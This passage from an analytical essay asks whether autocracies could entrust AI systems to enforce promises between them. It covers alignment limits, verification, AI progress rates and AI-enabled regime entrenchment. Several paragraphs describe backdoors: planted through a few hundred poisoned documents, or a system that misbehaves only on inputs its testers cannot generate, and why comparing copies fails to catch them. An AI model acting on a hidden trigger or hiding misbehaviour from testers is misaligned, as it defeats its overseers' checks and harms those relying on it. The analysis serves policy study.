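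A more serious doubt is whether developers can make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Nobody has solved this problem, known as alignment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could commit not to use powerful AI to trample weaker countries, notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution like the one they describe needs only an easier version of alignment. In their view, human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could stop others from using anything better, so it could use very slow and expensive checks.

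Two autocracies could not stop the United States from building better AI. The AI enforcing their promises would have to keep up with foreign systems that might attack or deceive it, so the two governments would have less time to check it. They would also lack the uncontested military and economic dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume in discussing the institution's defence.

Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether even a dominant institution could protect itself from hacking, because centralised power might be vulnerable in ways that dispersed power is not. If two governments shared an enforcer, each government's intelligence service would also have a motive to break into it.

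The parties also have to reach the original bargain, which Finnveden and colleagues think is a much larger obstacle than expense. Their testing methods mostly suit a single institution checking its own AI for drift or accidents. They acknowledge that a system could choose to misbehave only on an input that its testers can't generate, and suggest extra supervision and tools that reveal its internal calculations. When two governments that distrust each other build the system, one of them may have planted a backdoor triggered by such an input.

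### Who would control the enforcer

In the example of the drones, both governments have something to fear from each decision about the system.

| Decision | What the client fears if the patron controls it | What the patron fears if the client controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the system | It will ignore a real attack | It will treat every riot as an attack |
| Who holds the hardware | The patron will switch it off in a crisis | The client will seize the drones |
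| Who can change it | The patron will narrow the promise | The client will widen the promise |
| Who inspects it | The patron will learn how the palace guard works | The client will learn how the patron's weapons work |

The patron would probably build most of the system, because it has more chips and engineers. The client would then have to believe that the patron had left itself no way to call off the drones, which is hardly easier than believing the original promise. The two governments want an enforcer because they distrust each other, but to build one, each has to trust the other's engineers or be able to check everything they do.

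The partners might need to trust each other only while they build the system, so the problem is not completely circular. If Khrushchev and Mao had set up an enforcer in 1957, it could have delivered the promised model bomb in 1959 even though Khrushchev no longer wanted to send it. Governments on good terms could bind themselves and their successors to keep their promises if relations worsen. But a promise that nobody can revoke is more dangerous to make, and Khrushchev may have been willing to sign partly because he knew he could change his mind.

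Rulers who refuse to create an independent court may not want an independent armed AI system either. The client would be letting a foreign-built force into his capital, and the drones defending his palace could also be used to surround it. Mao turned down a joint submarine fleet in Chinese harbours for a similar reason.

It would also be hard to define when the client is entitled to a rescue. In 2022, Kazakhstan's president blamed foreign-trained terrorists for the country's unrest. An AI judge would have had to decide within hours whether he was right, using evidence mostly from his own government. If its copies disagreed and it chose the cautious option, it would presumably keep the drones on the ground. Because the facts are usually unclear on the first day of an uprising, a client in real danger could lose its protection.

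### Ways to get by with less trust

Engineers from both countries could build the system together, choosing the data and watching every stage of training. Socialist countries ran the nuclear institute at Dubna together with some success, so such a project may be feasible, and it would make crude sabotage harder. But a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, so each side would have to check a vast amount of text that the other might have tampered with. A client state with few experts could miss a backdoor even if its engineers attended every training session.

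Each government could also keep its own copy. If both copies run the same program on the same facts, and the engineers have removed any randomness, they should give the same answer. A difference would show that somebody had altered a copy or its information. Comparing copies guards against later tampering, but not against a backdoor that was there from the start. Every copy would contain the backdoor, so even a majority vote among eleven copies wouldn't help.

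The partners would still need a rule for when the copies disagree. If both copies must agree before the drones fly, the patron can prevent a rescue by corrupting its own copy. If one copy is enough, the client can launch the drones by corrupting its own. A third copy could break ties, but both governments would have to trust whoever held it.

When states inspect each other, the inspectors learn secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a mechanism inside AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, checking that states follow agreed rules without exposing everything else they do. The devices would need enclosures able to resist tampering by highly motivated states. Russia would also probably have to use Chinese-made chips to check on China. *Demonstrating Restraint* still lists verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem.

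Inspection is difficult even when both sides want it to succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had high-level access to the AI company Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Two secret services inspecting each other's AI would presumably disclose less and disagree more about what the evidence meant.

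The most practical reply is to limit the enforcer to small tasks. An AI system could hold a payment for oil and release it when the tanker arrives, which both governments can verify. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other secretly controls the system. If the account holds $100 million and the arrangement is worth $20 million to a government, its expected loss is only $5 million, so it should accept. But if a ruler values staying in power at 100 and a military pact at 4, a 5% chance that the armed enforcer will remove him is an expected loss of 5, so he should refuse. Limited enforcers would therefore help mainly with trade, which autocracies can already manage fairly well by paying in instalments.

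A patron might also bind itself without building anything jointly with its client. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let a country make irrevocable commitments on its own, for example to retaliate after an attack with weapons of mass destruction. The client would not have to give up control of anything, but it would still have to check that the commitment was real. A patron that gains bargaining power by keeping its client unsure of its support would have little reason to make such a commitment.

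### How rapid AI progress raises the gain from betrayal

Even if two autocracies built an enforcer, the balance of power behind their compromise could soon change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

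*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

When progress speeds up, a partner that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks are than its partner's.

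| How far the partner is behind | Length doubles every 12 months | Every 7.2 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 36 months | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |

If Russian models are six months behind Chinese ones, as Sberbank estimates, then at METR's pace the Chinese models would handle tasks about three times as long. With a three-year lag, the tasks would be about a thousand times as long. But a country's power, including its military strength, does not grow in proportion to the length of tasks its AI can handle.

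METR's tests may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios in the table would not change if the tests overstated every model's abilities by the same factor, but Naam finds that the discrepancy is growing. This suggests that the real doubling time is longer and the gaps between partners are smaller than in the last column.

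AI is now speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI progress may or may not keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may slow researchers down. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI fully automates AI research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an early lead in AI could help a country develop better AI even faster and quickly alter the balance of power between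 states.

A partner that expects to be far ahead in a year has more to gain from breaking its promises, and that larger temptation can end cooperation even between patient rulers. The partner that is falling behind can foresee this, so it may leave the pact early or use its leverage while it still has it.

The enforcer would also become outdated. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow roughly a hundredfold in two years, so a system that was secure when the partners built it might soon face attackers it could not stop. The partners could agree to update it regularly, but then somebody would have the power to change it, and each update would be another chance to insert a backdoor.

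### When a partner becomes a subject

Suppose a patron's surveillance AI stays well ahead of its client's for ten years. The patron may learn that an officer is planning a coup before the client's ruler does, and can choose whether to warn him. It can also collect compromising information about every possible successor. The ruler's own people might find it very hard to remove him, but he would stay in power only as long as the patron wanted. No government is publicly known to have used AI to gain this much control over another, but the Soviet Union had something like this control over East Germany without AI.

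*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes assurances that one state's AI development will not threaten another's sovereignty, even if the overall balance of power shifts. It focuses particularly on protecting nuclear deterrents, which few client regimes have.

Better ways to make binding promises might harm weak partners. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that if the United States could make commitments about its use of powerful AI, adversaries might coerce it more easily. A small client state would be much easier to pressure than the United States. If the client could bind itself forever, its patron could demand permanent rights to its bases or a veto over its next ruler. Without that ability, the client can promise these things under pressure and break its word later.

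A bloc like this could last a long time because it would rely on obedience and need little trust. It would also depend heavily on what one government wanted, as the East European regimes did in 1989. Rulers who foresee becoming a patron's subjects have good reason to turn down its best surveillance tools while they can still manage without them.

### Each regime with its own AI

Regimes would need an enforcer much less if each could entrench itself. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant institution could use AI for everything it needs to survive, from gathering intelligence to commanding the military and producing energy. People could then no longer bring it down by refusing to work or obey. This would be a major change for a dictator, who now depends on soldiers who may go home, as Assad's did, and on colleagues who may depose him.

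The surveillance might also be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that eight AI chips, which together rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, were probably at least as fast as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, if the software had been good enough.

| Whom the regime watches | Yearly cost at 2022 prices | If computing becomes 100 times cheaper |
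|---|---|---|
| 20,000 officers and officials | $1.8 billion | $18 million |
| 10 million citizens | $876 billion | $8.8 billion |

The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A regime could start by watching its own officers and officials, who are the cheapest group to monitor and the most dangerous to a dictator.

This argument is still hypothetical. Governments already use AI to recognise faces and search through messages, but none has replaced its army and officials with machines. A ruler who tried would face the same questions at home about the AI's training, hardware and any changes made to it, because his own engineers could plant a backdoor in his machine guards. He could control them more easily than a foreign supplier, since he can set rival teams to check one another's work and arrest anyone he suspects. But once machines had replaced his army, a coup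 might take only a few people with access to the right computers.

China could probably go furthest on this route alone. Russia would need foreign chips, and smaller regimes would have to import nearly everything.

### Why rival states matter

Surveillance at home does not protect a regime from foreign rivals, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers crucial in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He is writing about regimes that try to remake their subjects' beliefs, such as Stalin's and Mao's, and notes that less ambitious autocracies have often lasted anyway.

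Stalin and Mao both kept power until they died, even though millions starved under them. Their regimes became milder under successors who were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth. Caplan thinks these later leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, but then it can't adopt foreign ideas. Eventually it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves.

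If there were no free countries, this dilemma would disappear. Officials would have nothing better to compare their own system with, and each regime would only have to keep up with others that were also stagnating. Caplan cites George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight one another endlessly and so "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Their hostility helps each of them keep its followers fervent. Autocracies in such a world would entrench one another without any trust, and friendship between them might even weaken that entrenchment. A world without free countries remains a thought experiment, since there are 87 democracies.

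Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. The estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one is left. Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and they concern world government rather than alliances, but they show how much protection Caplan sees in having many separate states. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* likewise argues that a lasting totalitarian regime would have to eliminate external competition as well as internal resistance. No past regime has come close, but the article argues there is some chance that AI and other new technologies will soon make this possible.

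AI could weaken part of Caplan's argument. Caplan was skeptical that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule, because the main danger came from officials who secretly doubted the system, and cameras cannot detect such doubts. An AI system that had read an official's messages for twenty years might detect them. If their makers had succeeded in making their goals permanent, AI generals and censors would also not lose faith in the system the way human officials might after visiting a richer country.

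Caplan also suggested that a leader who never aged could avoid the problem of succession. That would probably help most dictators less than it would have helped Stalin or Mao. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This makes sense if most dictators lose power to their colleagues well before old age.

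Foreign competition is harder for a regime to remove with its own AI. In 2008 Caplan thought modern communications would spread any AI breakthrough too quickly for one country to dominate the world. Knowledge of AI has spread fast so far, and open Chinese models are only months behind the best closed ones in some respects. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. A regime that watched all its officers could still lose its leader to a foreign raid, as Venezuela did, or find that a rival's AI could disable its weapons. To prevent that, it would need strong AI and weapons of its own, or a partner willing to risk a war for it.
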